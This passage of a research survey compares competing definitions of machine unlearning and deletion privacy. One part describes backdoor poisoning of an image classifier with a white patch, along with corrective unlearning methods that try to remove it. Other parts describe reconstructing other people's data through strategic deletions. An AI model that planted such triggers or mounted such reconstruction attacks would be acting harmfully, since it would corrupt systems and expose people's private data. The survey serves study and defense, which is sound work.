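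If S contains every example of the concept, the two references are the same. Otherwise, an unlearning method has to generalize from S to examples nobody has identified. Triantafillou and colleagues call their definition a sketch and leave open how close the match must be. They also acknowledge that an incomplete S does not determine which concept it represents. For example, a few hundred documents about nerve gas could represent nerve gas, chemical weapons or chemistry.

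### Memorization and cross-influence

Two scores help predict what data deletion will do to a model. Let f be a model trained on all the data and f₋ᵢ a model trained without example i, which has input xᵢ and label yᵢ. The *memorization score*, which Feldman introduced, measures how much the example affects the model's prediction on that same example:

mem(i) = Pr[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ] − Pr[f₋ᵢ(xᵢ) = yᵢ].

Suppose someone has labeled a photo of a cat "chair". Models trained on that photo might repeat the wrong label 98% of the time, and models trained without it 1% of the time. The difference gives the photo a score of 0.97. An ordinary cat photo would score close to 0, because a model can learn to label it correctly from the other cat photos.

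*Cross-influence*, which Triantafillou and colleagues take from *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (2025), measures the effect of example i on the prediction for a different example j:

xinf(i, j) = Pr[f(xⱼ) = yⱼ] − Pr[f₋ᵢ(xⱼ) = yⱼ].

Triantafillou and colleagues use the two scores to predict three possible results of data deletion. Suppose the forget set is ten photos of zebras.

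- If hundreds of similar zebra photos remain, both scores are low. Deletion changes almost nothing, and the model still recognizes the ten deleted zebras.
- If the ten photos are odd ones, each taken in fog or from a strange angle, the model may recognize them only because it memorized them. Memorization is then high and cross-influence low, so the model fails on those ten photos and nothing else.
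- If they are the only zebra photos in the training data, both scores are high. The model fails on the ten photos and on other zebras too.

Knowledge removal requires the last result in all three cases, because its reference has never seen a zebra.

Both formulas remove one example at a time, which can make their predictions misleading. If the training data contains two copies of the mislabeled cat, removing either one changes little, so each has a memorization score near 0, even though removing both changes the prediction. The scores therefore have to be calculated for the whole forget set. Cross-influence, as defined here, also measures only effects on other training examples, which a large network may classify correctly whatever else is deleted. The wider loss in the zebra case would show up mainly on new photos.

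A differentially private model is an extreme version of the first case. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* proves that a privacy guarantee limits memorization. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, a single example's memorization score is at most about 0.05. Deleting one photo therefore requires little or no change to the model, but the model may still recognize zebras very well, and removing that knowledge would take a large change.

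The distinction also affects how to interpret experimental results. Triantafillou and colleagues discuss a finding that gradient ascent and NPO can stop a model from producing a target sentence while paraphrases of it become more likely. That is a failure if the goal was to remove the knowledge in the sentence, but not necessarily if it was to remove the influence of that one sentence.

### One word with opposite meanings

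Yoon and colleagues published a similar argument two months later, in June 2026, but they reserve "machine unlearning" for what Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining. They want other names for everything else, and sort the rest into five overlapping categories:

- suppression, which makes selected outputs less likely
- obfuscation, which scrambles the model's internal activity on a topic
- editing, which replaces one answer with another
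- refusal, which trains the model to decline or say "I don't know"
- inference-time intervention, such as a filter on the model's outputs

| What the result must match | Triantafillou and colleagues | Yoon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained without the forget set | Untraining | Machine unlearning |
| A model trained without any example of a concept | Unlearning | Machine unlearning, if someone can list all the examples |
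| A policy on what the model may say | Neither term | One of the five other categories |

Yoon and colleagues' main reason is that what counts as forgetting a topic depends on a policy. A request to forget bomb-making could cover only step-by-step instructions or a good deal of chemistry, and the training data does not determine which. Triantafillou and colleagues' definition has the same problem, since someone has to decide which documents belong in S_full. Choosing a forget set also takes judgment, but once the set is chosen, the reference is fixed.

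Both papers answer objections. One is that researchers already distinguish "data unlearning" from "concept unlearning". Triantafillou and colleagues reply that nobody has defined these terms precisely, so it is unclear whether they describe the method or the result. Deleting a few data points can have no effect or remove a whole concept. Another objection is that each paper could state which problem it studies. They reply that a shared vocabulary would make results easier to compare. That is true, but the field now has two proposed vocabularies that conflict.

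Yoon and colleagues consider five objections:

1. Making a model forget a topic is unlearning in the everyday sense. They agree that the work is valuable but say that sharing a name hides the difference in what each method guarantees.
2. It may be enough for a model not to answer. They accept this where exposure is the only concern, but not where the data's influence has to go.
3. Nobody can retrain a frontier model for each request. They reply that a goal can be worth defining even if it is hard to reach.
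4. The retrained model may be the wrong reference, since it can make up answers or still know the deleted information from other sources. They reply that deletion promises neither accuracy nor silence.
5. "Unlearning" could remain an umbrella term with qualifiers. They call this a reasonable compromise if each qualifier comes with a stated guarantee and reference.

The last answer leaves little disagreement about substance. A paper that names its reference is clear under either vocabulary.

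Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Similar Samples*, disagree with both papers about what the original definition covers. They argue that removing an example's influence includes removing what the model learned from similar examples, so even retraining from scratch may not be enough. They measure influence by mutual information, which is how much can be learned about the example from the model. In their experiments, most methods left traces of a deleted example when similar ones remained in the data.

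This standard is hard to apply to deletion requests. Suppose Dana's twin is also a patient and has the same reading. The clinic's average still reveals something about Dana after Dana withdraws, but it would have done so even if Dana had never been a patient. To eliminate that influence, the clinic would also have to remove the twin's data, which the twin never requested.

### A fact with several sources

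Suppose a newspaper withdraws its articles from a training set. Some of them report a mayor's resignation, which an encyclopedia still in the set also mentions. *DUSK* (2025), a benchmark for this situation, treats such shared knowledge as something the model should keep. Yoon and colleagues agree, because the model can learn the fact from data it is allowed to use.

Data deletion may still weaken the model's knowledge of the fact. If the newspaper covered the resignation fifty times and the encyclopedia mentions it once, a retrained model may recall it less reliably, and the unlearned model should match that. Knowledge removal would also take out the encyclopedia's sentence. If the city wants the chatbot never to mention the resignation, whatever its sources, it is asking for suppression.

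### "Forget Stephen King"

Yoon and colleagues use a request to forget a novelist to show how vague a topic can be. The request could cover facts about the novelist's life, the text of the novels, quotations from them, or discussion of the film adaptations. If a publisher withdraws the novels, the forget set is their text, and a model retrained without it would still be able to describe the plots from reviews and summaries.

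Someone who asks for a novel's removal might also expect the model to get worse at fan fiction based on it. *The Erasure Illusion* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that a measure could show success on the novel but almost no change on the fan fiction. It compared such measures on forget sets and on related text that a model could have learned to produce from them. The results differed noticeably in 61.1% of cases, usually because the related text seemed less thoroughly forgotten. This difference is a failure if the goal is to remove knowledge, but it could be the correct result of deleting examples, since a model retrained without the novel may also write good fan fiction.

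In practice, what a model forgets depends partly on the data used to protect its other knowledge. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, tried to remove knowledge of the 1986 Challenger disaster from a small Llama model while keeping facts such as the year of the shuttle's first flight. Their method combined gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on questions to be kept. Before unlearning, the model answered 51% of the test questions it was supposed to keep. After unlearning, it answered 24% when the training data was based on an older benchmark, and 45% when the data marked the topic's boundary in detail, including questions about nearby topics and unrelated uses of the word "Challenger".

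### Facts that follow from other facts

A model can lose a fact and still be able to deduce it from others. Suppose a developer wants to remove the fact that Paris is the capital of France. If the model retains the facts that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and that it is in the capital of France, the model can deduce that Paris is the capital.

*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) turns this into a definition. Let K be the facts the model knew, U the facts a method removes, and R a set of deduction rules. The method *deeply unlearns* a fact if that fact cannot be derived from K∖U using R. Removing every fact would satisfy this definition, so the paper also defines a minimal version that keeps as many other facts as possible.

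There may be more than one minimal set of facts to remove. In the Paris example, the developer can break the deduction by removing either fact about the Eiffel Tower, and the request gives no reason to prefer one. The result also depends on the rules, since more rules allow more deductions. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes the practical task as tracing a fact back to the premises that support it and choosing which to remove. Model editing usually works in the other direction, by changing a premise and checking what follows from it.

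Data deletion does not involve this choice. The developer removes the listed documents, and if a retrained model could still deduce the capital from the remaining documents, the unlearned model should be able to as well.

### A skill learned from unauthorized data

Some training data mainly teaches a skill. In an example from Yoon and colleagues, a developer trains a model on worked mathematical reasoning that another company's model produced, although that company forbids this use. The other company then demands that the developer unlearn the data.

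The developer could train the model to refuse every problem in that dataset. Unlearning would then appear successful on a test that used only those problems, but the model would still be better at mathematics because of the data. Yoon and colleagues call this improvement a *derived capability*, an ability that plausibly comes from the forget set and extends beyond its examples. Other cases include a writing style picked up from an author and a hidden behavior planted with poisoned data.

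Suppose the model solved 40% of a set of new problems before it trained on the reasoning and 60% afterward. If a model retrained without that data solves 40%, the unlearned model should also solve about 40%. Solving 60% would suggest that the data still influences the model, and solving none would mean that the method had also removed mathematical ability the developer was entitled to keep. A utility test that compared the unlearned model only with the original would wrongly count the fall from 60% to 40% as damage.

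Triantafillou and colleagues' version of unlearning does not fit this complaint well. If the concept is mathematical reasoning, S_full also includes every textbook in the training data, so removing S_full would take away far more than the company can claim. Deleting the unauthorized dataset fits better, even though the dataset's effect on the model is a skill.

### Abilities that no set of examples accounts for

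Triantafillou and colleagues exclude general abilities from their definition because there may be no natural choice of S_full. For example, an image model's ability to detect edges could come from almost any photo. Removing every photo with an edge would leave almost no training data, so the reference model would be close to one that had learned nothing.

The limits of this exclusion are less clear. They list the removal of dangerous knowledge as an example of unlearning, but a model's ability to help with a chemical weapon may come partly from ordinary chemistry texts. The reference for unlearning could then be a model with little knowledge of chemistry. They also point out that researchers often work on language models whose training data they cannot see, so the documents in the forget set may never have been part of it. For such cases, they suggest broadening the definition to allow a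 forget set from outside D. That would help a method identify the target, but S_full would still be unknown.

### When only part of the corrupted data is known

Experiments on corrupted data had shown that the distinction matters in practice before either paper named it. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) study a developer who discovers that someone has tampered with the training data but can identify only some of the affected examples. The goal is to undo the harm from all the affected examples, including those the developer has not identified. The ideal result is a model trained without any manipulated data, which corresponds to A(D∖S_full).

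In one test, researchers added a small white patch to 500 (1%) of the CIFAR-10 training images and gave them all the same wrong label. The model learned to give that label to any image with the patch. The researchers then gave unlearning methods between 10% and 100% of the poisoned images as a forget set and measured accuracy on new images with the patch.

Retraining without the identified images worked when the developer knew all 500 poisoned images, but it was not enough when the developer knew only 80% of them, because the remaining 100 could teach the model the same association. Retraining counts as exact unlearning of the identified images however many there are, so a method can meet that definition and still leave the harmful behavior in place. Most of the other methods had the same problem because they also trained on the contaminated retain set.

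One exception was selective synaptic dampening, which shrinks weights that matter much more for the forget set than for the rest of the data. It removed the effect of the patch when given only 10% of the poisoned images, but it also lowered accuracy on other images by about nine percentage points. It did not help at all in a second test, where Goel and colleagues swapped the labels of many cats and dogs. They found that a few weights were extremely important for the patch, but none were as important for the swapped labels, whose effect seemed to be spread across the network.

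*Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of this pattern to how regular the corruption is. If someone mislabels random images, an undiscovered error mostly affects the model's answer on that image. A patch is shared across images, so the model can learn it from a few undiscovered ones. Retraining therefore does worse on regular corruption when some of it remains undiscovered.

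Their own method adds new neurons to the network, steers the remaining corruption into them during further training on the retain set, and then switches them off. It was the only method they tested that performed well across random mislabeling, swapped classes and poisoned images, with 10% to 100% of the corrupted data identified. The tests measured the accuracy of small image classifiers, so they show that the model's behavior recovered but not that its weights match the distribution A(D∖S_full).

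*Subtract the Corruption* (2025) needs neither the original training data nor the forget set. It fine-tunes the model on a small sample of similarly corrupted examples, then subtracts the resulting change in the weights, much as Rezaei and colleagues did with earlier checkpoints.

Approximate unlearning methods can fail even when all the corrupted data is known. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments in which existing methods often failed to remove the effect of poisoning, even though the forget set contained every poisoned example. Finding only some of the corrupted data adds to this problem.

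### Changing the distribution of the data

In *Distributional Machine Unlearning via Selective Data Removal*, Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025) consider a developer who has already identified the examples from an unwanted group, such as toxic comments, and wants to know how few of them they can delete and still remove most of the group's influence.

They treat the unwanted data as samples from a distribution p₁ and the data to be kept as samples from p₂. An edited data distribution p satisfies *(α, ε)-distributional unlearning* if

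KL(p₁ ‖ p) ≥ α and KL(p₂ ‖ p) ≤ ε.

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how poorly the second distribution describes data from the first. The first condition requires p to be far from the unwanted data, and the second requires p to stay close to the data worth keeping. This ε limits damage to the kept data, not the difference from a retrained model.

Suppose faulty cuffs gave the clinic readings that average 150, while its good readings average 130. Both groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 10. For such curves, the divergence is the squared difference between the averages divided by twice the variance, which here is 400/200 = 2. Deleting all the faulty readings gives α = 2 and ε = 0.

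The definition can favour edits that go further than retraining would. If the clinic accepts ε = 0.1, it can lower the average of the edited distribution to about 125.5 and reach α = 3. A model retrained on only the good readings would miss that target, even though it is what the clinic should want. By contrast, Triantafillou and colleagues' definition treats any departure from the retrained model, in either direction, as an error.

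Allouah and colleagues also prove that, under this definition, the best predictor trained on the edited data has a log loss on the unwanted group at least α − δ₁ above the lowest achievable, where δ₁ is the part of the divergence that comes from the inputs alone. The guaranteed increase is zero if, for example, the patients with unwanted readings are older than the others but age predicts blood pressure in the same way for both groups, because δ₁ then accounts for the whole divergence.

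Allouah and colleagues deleted photos of cats from CIFAR-10 and retrained a classifier. When they chose the photos by their statistical distance from the other data, deleting half of the cat photos halved the accuracy on cats. With random deletion, they had to remove about 1.6 times as many photos for the same drop. Accuracy on the other nine classes stayed at around 82%. But a model trained without any cat photos would not learn to label anything "cat", so half the original accuracy is still far from Triantafillou and colleagues' reference.

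The group's influence lasted longer in a toxic-comment detector. It still caught about 88% of profane comments until Allouah and colleagues had deleted roughly 80% of the profane examples from its training data. Even then, the best method for choosing which examples to delete lowered the detection rate by only about 20 percentage points.

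## Who the definition protects against

Even if everyone agrees on what to delete and the developer retrains from scratch, the deletion can expose personal information to someone who sees more than the final model. Definitions of data deletion therefore also differ in the observer they assume. In rough order of strength, an observer might see:

1. only the model released after the deletion
2. the models from before and after it
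3. everything the system stores, and perhaps everything it has shown to other people
4. a long series of releases, to which the observer can respond with new deletion requests

One person can be in several of these positions. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning*, separate people who contribute data, people who request deletions and people who use the model, and point out that an attacker with more of these roles is usually stronger. Dana has all three. (Someone with a language model may also question it or train it further, which calls for different tests.)

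### Comparing two releases

Anyone who saved an exact sum before a deletion can recover the deleted value by subtracting the new sum. If five people have the values 2, 5, 7, 9 and 12, the sum is 35. When the owner of the 9 leaves, the sum drops to 26, and the difference is 9. Liu, Ye and colleagues describe similar attacks on trained models, in which access to the model from both before and after deletion improves membership inference, although only experiments can show how often these attacks succeed.

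There are two arguments for accepting this risk. *Forget Unlearning* (Chourasia and Shah, 2023) leaves such comparisons out of its threat model because the right to be forgotten does not cover information published before the request. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues say that people should be free to delete their data even if the deletion exposes it, as long as they know the risk. Neither argument covers people who never asked for a deletion.

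Suppose the same five people publish the median of their values, taking the lower of the two middle values when the count is even. The median is 7. If the owner of the 9 leaves, the remaining values are 2, 5, 7 and 12, and the median becomes 5. That value belongs to someone who stayed, and the owner of the 9 could not have learned it without leaving. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues credit Carlini and colleagues with first observing that one person's deletion can harm another's privacy.

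Clustering can leak data in the same way. Suppose k-means splits seven blood-pressure readings into a group of 104, 106, 108 and 122 and a group of 130, 130 and 150, with centers at 110 and about 136.7. An attacker who owns the 150 deletes it. The second center falls to 130, so the 122 is now closer to it and changes groups. The final centers are 106 and about 127.3. The attacker can then subtract three times 106 from four times 110 to get 122, another patient's exact reading. The attacker can work out that the first group had four members, because any other size would mean that a fractional number of readings moved. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues simulated this attack on several kinds of random data and recovered other people's points several times per run.

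### Recovering a dataset through deletions

Releasing a median reveals somebody's exact value even if nobody leaves, so the median itself could be to blame. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues addressed this by proving that there is a task that an algorithm can perform privately on fixed data, but that exposes the remaining people once the algorithm has to support deletions.

Their dataset is a collection of distinct numbers between 1 and n, plus some blank records that belong to the attacker. The attack works as follows:

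1. The task comes with n fixed counting questions about the numbers, such as "how many are even?", divided into batches of t.
2. An algorithm has to answer only one batch, approximately. The number of blank records determines which one, and a rough count of them is enough. With fixed data, an algorithm can therefore add noise to the count and to the answers and satisfy differential privacy.
3. The attacker deletes 3k blank records, where k is the error allowed in the count. The algorithm now has to answer a different batch.
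4. After n/t rounds, the attacker has approximate answers to all n questions. By an earlier result of Dwork and Yekhanin, this is enough to reconstruct almost the whole dataset if the typical error is small compared with √n.

With a million questions in 100 batches and k = 10, the attacker needs 3,000 blank records to get every answer. In the theorem, the number of records the attacker needs can grow arbitrarily slowly as the dataset grows. This version allows a larger δ than is usual in differential privacy, and the attacker needs more records when the privacy settings are stricter.

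For this task, the attack works on any algorithm that stays accurate after every deletion, whether or not it retrains, so no accurate unlearning method can protect the people whose data remains. The theorem shows that a system can satisfy exact unlearning and still reveal nearly all of its data. Because the task is artificial, the theorem does not show how much an ordinary model leaks.

### Protecting the people who stay

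Cohen, Kohen and colleagues propose a definition for this risk. Let A(D, y₁, …, yᵢ) be the output after i deletions. They call an algorithm *k-undeleted-safe* when a single simulator, Sim, can imitate its later releases. Whatever the dataset D, and whichever distinct records people delete (at most k of them), the following must hold:

Sim(A(D), y₁, …, yⱼ) ≈ (A(D), A(D, y₁), …, A(D, y₁, …, yⱼ)).

The simulator is given only the first release and the deleted values. If it can reproduce all the later releases, then those releases reveal nothing about the remaining people beyond what the simulator's inputs already reveal. Stronger versions of the definition let the attacker see earlier releases before choosing the order of deletions or whose records to take over.

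The exact sum satisfies this definition because anyone who knows the original sum, 35, and the deleted value, 9, can calculate the new sum, 26. A public notice board also satisfies it, because anyone who saw the original board and knows which messages were removed can reproduce the new one. The exact median fails because the original median, 7, and the deleted value, 9, do not determine the new median, 5.

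A developer can also protect the remaining people from the first release. For a sum, the developer adds noise once and then subtracts each deleted value exactly. The error stays the same however many people leave, but protecting the deleted values as well requires error that grows with the logarithm of the number of deletions. The same approach works for Cao and Yang's models built from a small number of sums.

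However, an algorithm that ignores every deletion request also satisfies the definition, because its later releases reveal nothing new. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues ignore deletion requests as a simple way to publish a median safely. The definition therefore has to be paired with a requirement to delete. It also doesn't limit what the first release reveals, although the published version of the paper suggests a stricter form for an observer who arrives after some deletions.

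### Leaving no trace

Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020), in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, consider an observer who can read the data collector's memory and has seen everything that the collector told other people. They compare a world in which Dana gives data to the collector and later deletes it with a world in which Dana never contacted the collector. Let M be the collector's memory and V everything that others saw in the first world, and let M₀ and V₀ be the same for the second. For every test T,

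|Pr[T(M, V) = 1] − Pr[T(M₀, V₀) = 1]|

must be negligible.

Definitions about models ignore how a system stores files and checks logins, but both can reveal information about deletions. If a server stores files side by side, the gap left by a deleted file can reveal its size. If the server doesn't check logins, someone could store a file under Dana's name, check later whether it had disappeared, and so learn that Dana had deleted an account.

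The biggest restriction is that the collector can never show Dana's data to anyone else, even before a deletion request. This rules out the notice board and a published exact sum. Garg and colleagues offer a weaker definition for collectors that share data with others who also honor deletions, such as a small storage company that rents space from a larger one and forwards every deletion request. Both definitions assume an honest collector, because a dishonest one could always keep a secret copy.

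### Deletion as control

Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*, object that nobody would post on a notice board that no one else could read. They also reject Godin and Lamontagne's earlier, looser version of the rule, which lets a collector keep anything that other people have already seen. Under that version, a notice board that recorded who had read each message could keep every message that someone had read.

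*Deletion-as-control* lets the collector use Dana's data freely until Dana asks for deletion. After that, the collector's memory and future behavior may depend on the data only through the effect the data has already had on other people. If Bob copied Dana's message, his copy can stay on the message board, but the collector must delete Dana's original.

To make this precise, let R be the collector's random choices. Record the messages that everyone except Dana sent. A simulator then picks alternative random choices R′, and the collector runs again with R′ and only those recorded messages. The definition has two conditions:

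- the distributions of R and R′ are within ε and δ of each other
- the collector's memory is the same in both runs with probability at least 1 − δ.

The collector must therefore have a plausible explanation for its memory that does not involve Dana. A notice board meets this requirement if it deletes the message and its storage keeps no trace of past entries. An exact sum also meets it if it subtracts the deleted value and keeps no old copy.

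Some systems satisfy the definition without acting on withdrawals. Suppose the clinic's only file is a running total that starts at a secret random number from 0 to 999 and wraps around after 999. The clinic adds Dana's 166 and ignores the later withdrawal. A starting number 166 higher would have produced the same total without Dana, and every starting number was equally likely, so the clinic satisfies the definition with ε = δ = 0. A clinic could also satisfy it by training a model with differential privacy, deleting the dataset and ignoring all withdrawals. Thudi and colleagues object to definitions that let a model owner do nothing and claim success. Cohen, Smith and colleagues disagree because differentially private training leaves almost nothing to remove.

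That reply is weaker for groups, because the guarantee weakens as more people leave. The model could still work well after everyone had left, unlike a model retrained on no data. Cohen, Smith and colleagues accept that this outcome is wrong for data collected without proper consent, because a regulator may want the company to lose all benefit from that data. They also acknowledge that breaking their definition does not correspond to any particular attack, which makes it harder to say what harm a violation causes.

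### Counting only what the system keeps

Under the usual definitions, the unlearned model has to match one retrained on the whole retain set, even if the system had already discarded most of that set. Lu and colleagues instead consider an observer who can obtain only what the system stores. Let I(D, S) be everything stored after training on D and deleting S, including the model. An algorithm satisfies *system-aware (ε, δ)-unlearning* if every dataset D has a subset D′, chosen before anyone knows the requests, such that for every forget set S and every set F of possible stored states,

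Pr[I(D, S) ∈ F] ≤ e^ε · Pr[I(D′∖S, ∅) ∈ F] + δ,

and the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. If D′ is the whole dataset, the comparison is again with ordinary retraining.

For a support vector machine, D′ can be just the support vectors. Suppose a clinic labels patients with readings of 100, 110 and 120 healthy, and patients with readings of 140 and 150 at risk. The boundary is at 130, halfway between the support vectors 120 and 140. If the patient at 110 leaves, nothing has to change. If the patient at 120 leaves, full retraining would use 110 and move the boundary to 125. A system that had stored only the support vectors would have only the reading of 140 left and no healthy reading to compare it with. The definition allows this, so the developer needs a separate check on utility.

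The benefit is lower memory use. Lu and colleagues give an algorithm for linear classification that keeps an example only if earlier ones don't cover that part of the data well. With a million examples, 10 features and one choice of settings, it would store about 140,000 examples, ignoring constants. Exact unlearning under the usual definition needs storage proportional to the size of the dataset.

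The main objection is that discarded data may still be accessible. Lu and colleagues argue that examples the system never used or stored cannot leak from it. But the patients still know their own readings, another hospital may have copies, and a language model's training text may still be on the web. Someone with that data could retrain on the full retain set and compare the result with the unlearned model.

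Another weakness is that deleted data can influence which other examples the system keeps. Suppose the clinic always keeps Dana's reading. It also keeps all the even readings if Dana's is above 150, and all the odd ones otherwise. If Dana is not in the data, it keeps everything. After Dana withdraws, the clinic deletes Dana's reading of 166 and is left with only even readings. This satisfies the system-aware definition exactly, because a clinic that started with only those even readings would store the same file. But anyone who knows the rule can tell from the file that Dana's reading was above 150.

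Lu and colleagues offer a proof that D′∖S never reveals more about S than D∖S does. The proof assumes that D∖S determines D′∖S, which is not true in this example. The definition is safer if the rule for choosing what to keep does not depend on data that someone might later delete.

### Requests that respond to earlier releases

People may ask for their data to be deleted because of what a model has revealed. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) showed that methods with perfect guarantees for deletion requests fixed in advance can fail when requests depend on earlier releases.

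For example, a clinic might publish one reading chosen at random from 100, 130 and 160, and draw again only if the patient whose reading it published leaves. If the patient at 100 had always planned to leave, the clinic then shows 130 or 160 with equal probability, just as retraining would. But if this patient leaves only after seeing 160 published, the clinic shows 160 every time the patient leaves, while retraining would show it only half the time.

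The problem is that the page reveals the clinic's random choice. Gupta and colleagues prove that a guarantee for fixed requests also holds for adaptive ones if the releases reveal the algorithm's internal randomness only in a differentially private way. In their experiments, less noise than the theorem requires was enough to stop their attacks.

Chourasia and Shah argue that matching retraining is not enough even then, because the remaining data may itself depend on the deleted record. Suppose a company publishes the sum of three people's values, which are either −2, −1 and 2 (sum −1) or −2, 1 and 2 (sum 1). If the sum is negative, everyone with a negative value leaves, and otherwise everyone with a positive value leaves. The new sum is 2 in the first case and −2 in the second, so someone who sees only the new sum and knows how people reacted can tell whether the deleted middle value was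 −1 or 1, even though the company recalculated the sum perfectly.

They extend this to a theorem about a method that matches retraining exactly, even when deletion requests are adaptive. An attacker who plans the earlier requests can identify a record deleted at step i from the next release alone with probability at least 1 − (1/2)^(i−3), which is over 99% by the tenth step.

Their own definition compares the unlearned model with the output of some procedure that never sees the deleted record. The Rényi divergence between the two must be at most ε for every adaptive request strategy. The comparison procedure does not have to be retraining, so a method that always returns the same untrained model passes. The definition also prohibits hidden files that might preserve deleted data.

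It rules out the exact sum, as the example shows, and the notice board. Suppose Bob deletes his message if Dana's mentioned him, and Charlie deletes his if it did not. After Dana's message is gone, readers can still tell from the board whether her message mentioned Bob. Chourasia and Shah prove that when deletion requests can respond to earlier releases, protecting deleted records requires some privacy for the remaining ones. If a method satisfies their definition with parameter 0.1 for fixed requests and gives the remaining records Rényi differential privacy with parameter 0.2, then it satisfies the definition with parameter 0.1 + 5 × 0.2 = 1.1 when requests respond to five earlier releases.

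| Definition | Exact sum | Notice board | What it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues (matching retraining) | Permitted | Does not apply | A deleted record, if the remaining data does not reveal it |
| Chourasia and Shah | Ruled out | Ruled out | A deleted record, even if others reacted to it |
| Garg and colleagues | Ruled out | Ruled out | A deleted record, from everyone |
| Cohen, Smith and colleagues | Permitted | Permitted | A person's control over the collector's later use of a record |
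| Cohen, Kohen and colleagues | Permitted | Permitted | The remaining records, from people who delete theirs |

Chourasia and Shah's definition still checks each release separately. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues show how this can fail to protect against an observer who saves an old release. Suppose a clinic first publishes a random number from 0 to 999, say 512. When Dana leaves, the clinic adds her reading to that number and publishes the sum, 678. Either number alone is random, but an observer who has both can subtract them to get Dana's reading, 166.

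### Certifying one release or the whole series

Hidden files can also cause leaks over many releases, even if all the requests were fixed in advance. Suppose the clinic forgets to remove Dana's reading from its private total, so its average stays four points too high. If each published figure has fresh noise with a standard deviation of 12, the error is hard to detect from a single figure. But the noise in the average of 100 figures has a standard deviation of only 1.2, which makes the error easy to see. Chourasia and Shah prove that a method can satisfy the usual guarantee for each release and still eventually reveal a deleted record completely.

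Shang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning*, give names to the two standards. *Pointwise* certification requires each published model to be within ε and δ of a retrained model with the same kind of noise. *Pathwise* certification requires this for all T published models together:

(published model 1, …, published model T) ≈ (noisy retrained model 1, …, noisy retrained model T).

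If each unlearned model can differ from its retrained counterpart by up to τ before noise is added, pointwise certification needs noise proportional to τ/ε. Pathwise certification over T deletions needs √T times as much, or ten times as much for 100 deletions. The clinic would need the same increase to prevent someone from getting a clear answer by averaging 100 figures.

The alternative is to make τ smaller by computing each update more accurately. Shang and colleagues do this with Newton steps, which use the curvature of the loss to move toward the retrained model. They study regularized linear models with about as many parameters as examples, and allow deletions of up to a fixed fraction of the data. The number of steps needed per deletion depends on whether the developer may keep an unpublished, noise-free model between deletions:

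| What the developer keeps | Each release certified | Whole series certified |
|---|---|---|
| A private model without noise | 1 step | 2 steps |
| Only the published model | 2 steps | 3 steps |

Without a private model, each update starts from a noisy model and must also correct that noise. The results hold with high probability over datasets rather than for every dataset. Shang and colleagues prove that their method cannot use fewer steps with the same settings.

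Pathwise certification accounts for errors that build up across releases, but it doesn't limit everything an observer could learn from them. The proofs assume the order of deletions is fixed in advance, so they don't cover deletion requests made in response to a release. The certified series also begins after the first deletion, so it leaves out the original model. Because the comparison is with a series of retrained models, an observer can still learn whatever the differences between those models reveal through the noise, including information about people whose data was not deleted.

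## Whether one general definition is available

The definitions described so far differ in what must be removed, what the result is compared with and whom unlearning should protect against. Most still have the same structure, which might be enough for a single general definition.

### The common template

Under most definitions, unlearning succeeds if what an observer sees afterward is close to what the same observer would see in some reference situation. In symbols,

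dist(V, V_ref) ≤ τ.

V is the distribution of everything the observer sees after unlearning, and V_ref is the distribution of what they would see in the reference situation. The function dist measures the difference between them, and τ is the largest difference allowed. In the example of Dana's clinic, the observer might be someone who sees only the updated website, and the reference situation might be one in which the clinic never recruited Dana. With τ = 0, the website has to show 126.

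Two published definitions already leave part of this open. Yoon and colleagues fix the reference as the retrained model but let the user choose the distance, which may compare only the models' answers to a chosen set of prompts. Koloskova and colleagues fix the distance and leave the choice of reference open, as long as it comes from an algorithm that never sees the forget set. The template leaves both open and adds the observer. Five definitions fill it in as follows:

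| Definition | Target | Reference | Observer | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | One training example | Retrained model | Someone who can read the new model's weights | Within ε, or within ε and δ |
| Garg and colleagues | Everything a person gave the collector | A world in which that person never contacted the collector | Someone who reads the collector's memory and saw everything it told others | Negligible difference |
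| Cohen, Smith and colleagues | The collector's later use of a person's data | A run with other random choices and only the messages that everyone else sent | Someone who reads the collector's memory | Random choices within ε and δ, and almost always the same memory |
| Cohen, Kohen and colleagues | What deletions reveal about the people who stay | An imitation made from the first release and the deleted values | People who delete their data and see every release | Approximately the same distribution |
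| Triantafillou and colleagues | A concept or behavior | A model trained without any example of it | Someone who sees the model | Left open |

The reference can also be a world in which the person deleted a different record. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues describe a definition by Gao and colleagues in which a person contributes two records and later deletes one, and nobody else should be able to tell which. Both worlds include a deletion, so the definition allows others to notice that one took place. An exact sum fails this test. If the person's records are 9 and 7, a sum of 35 falls to 26 when the 9 is deleted and to 28 when the 7 is deleted.

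A single proof can cover many definitions written this way. If two distributions are within ε and δ of each other, so are the results of any computation an observer runs on them. A guarantee against someone who reads a model's weights therefore also holds against someone who can only query the model. Guarantees also add up when a developer uses a substitute reference. With δ = 0, if the unlearned model is within ε = 0.5 of the substitute and the substitute is within 0.3 of the retrained model, then the unlearned model is within 0.8 of the retrained model, because e^0.5 × e^0.3 = e^0.8.

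Two definitions from earlier sections fit the template less well. Allouah and colleagues require the edited data to be far from the unwanted group, so an edit can score better by going further than retraining would. Alkhatib and colleagues compare a model's outputs with a list of acceptable ones. That list does not describe what would have happened in any other situation, though a defender of the template could still call it a reference.

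### Opposite verdicts on the same system

Definitions that share the template can still classify the same system differently. A clinic that publishes an exact sum and subtracts each withdrawn value meets Guo and colleagues' definition but not Garg and colleagues'. If both define unlearning, they contradict each other on whether the clinic has unlearned Dana's reading.

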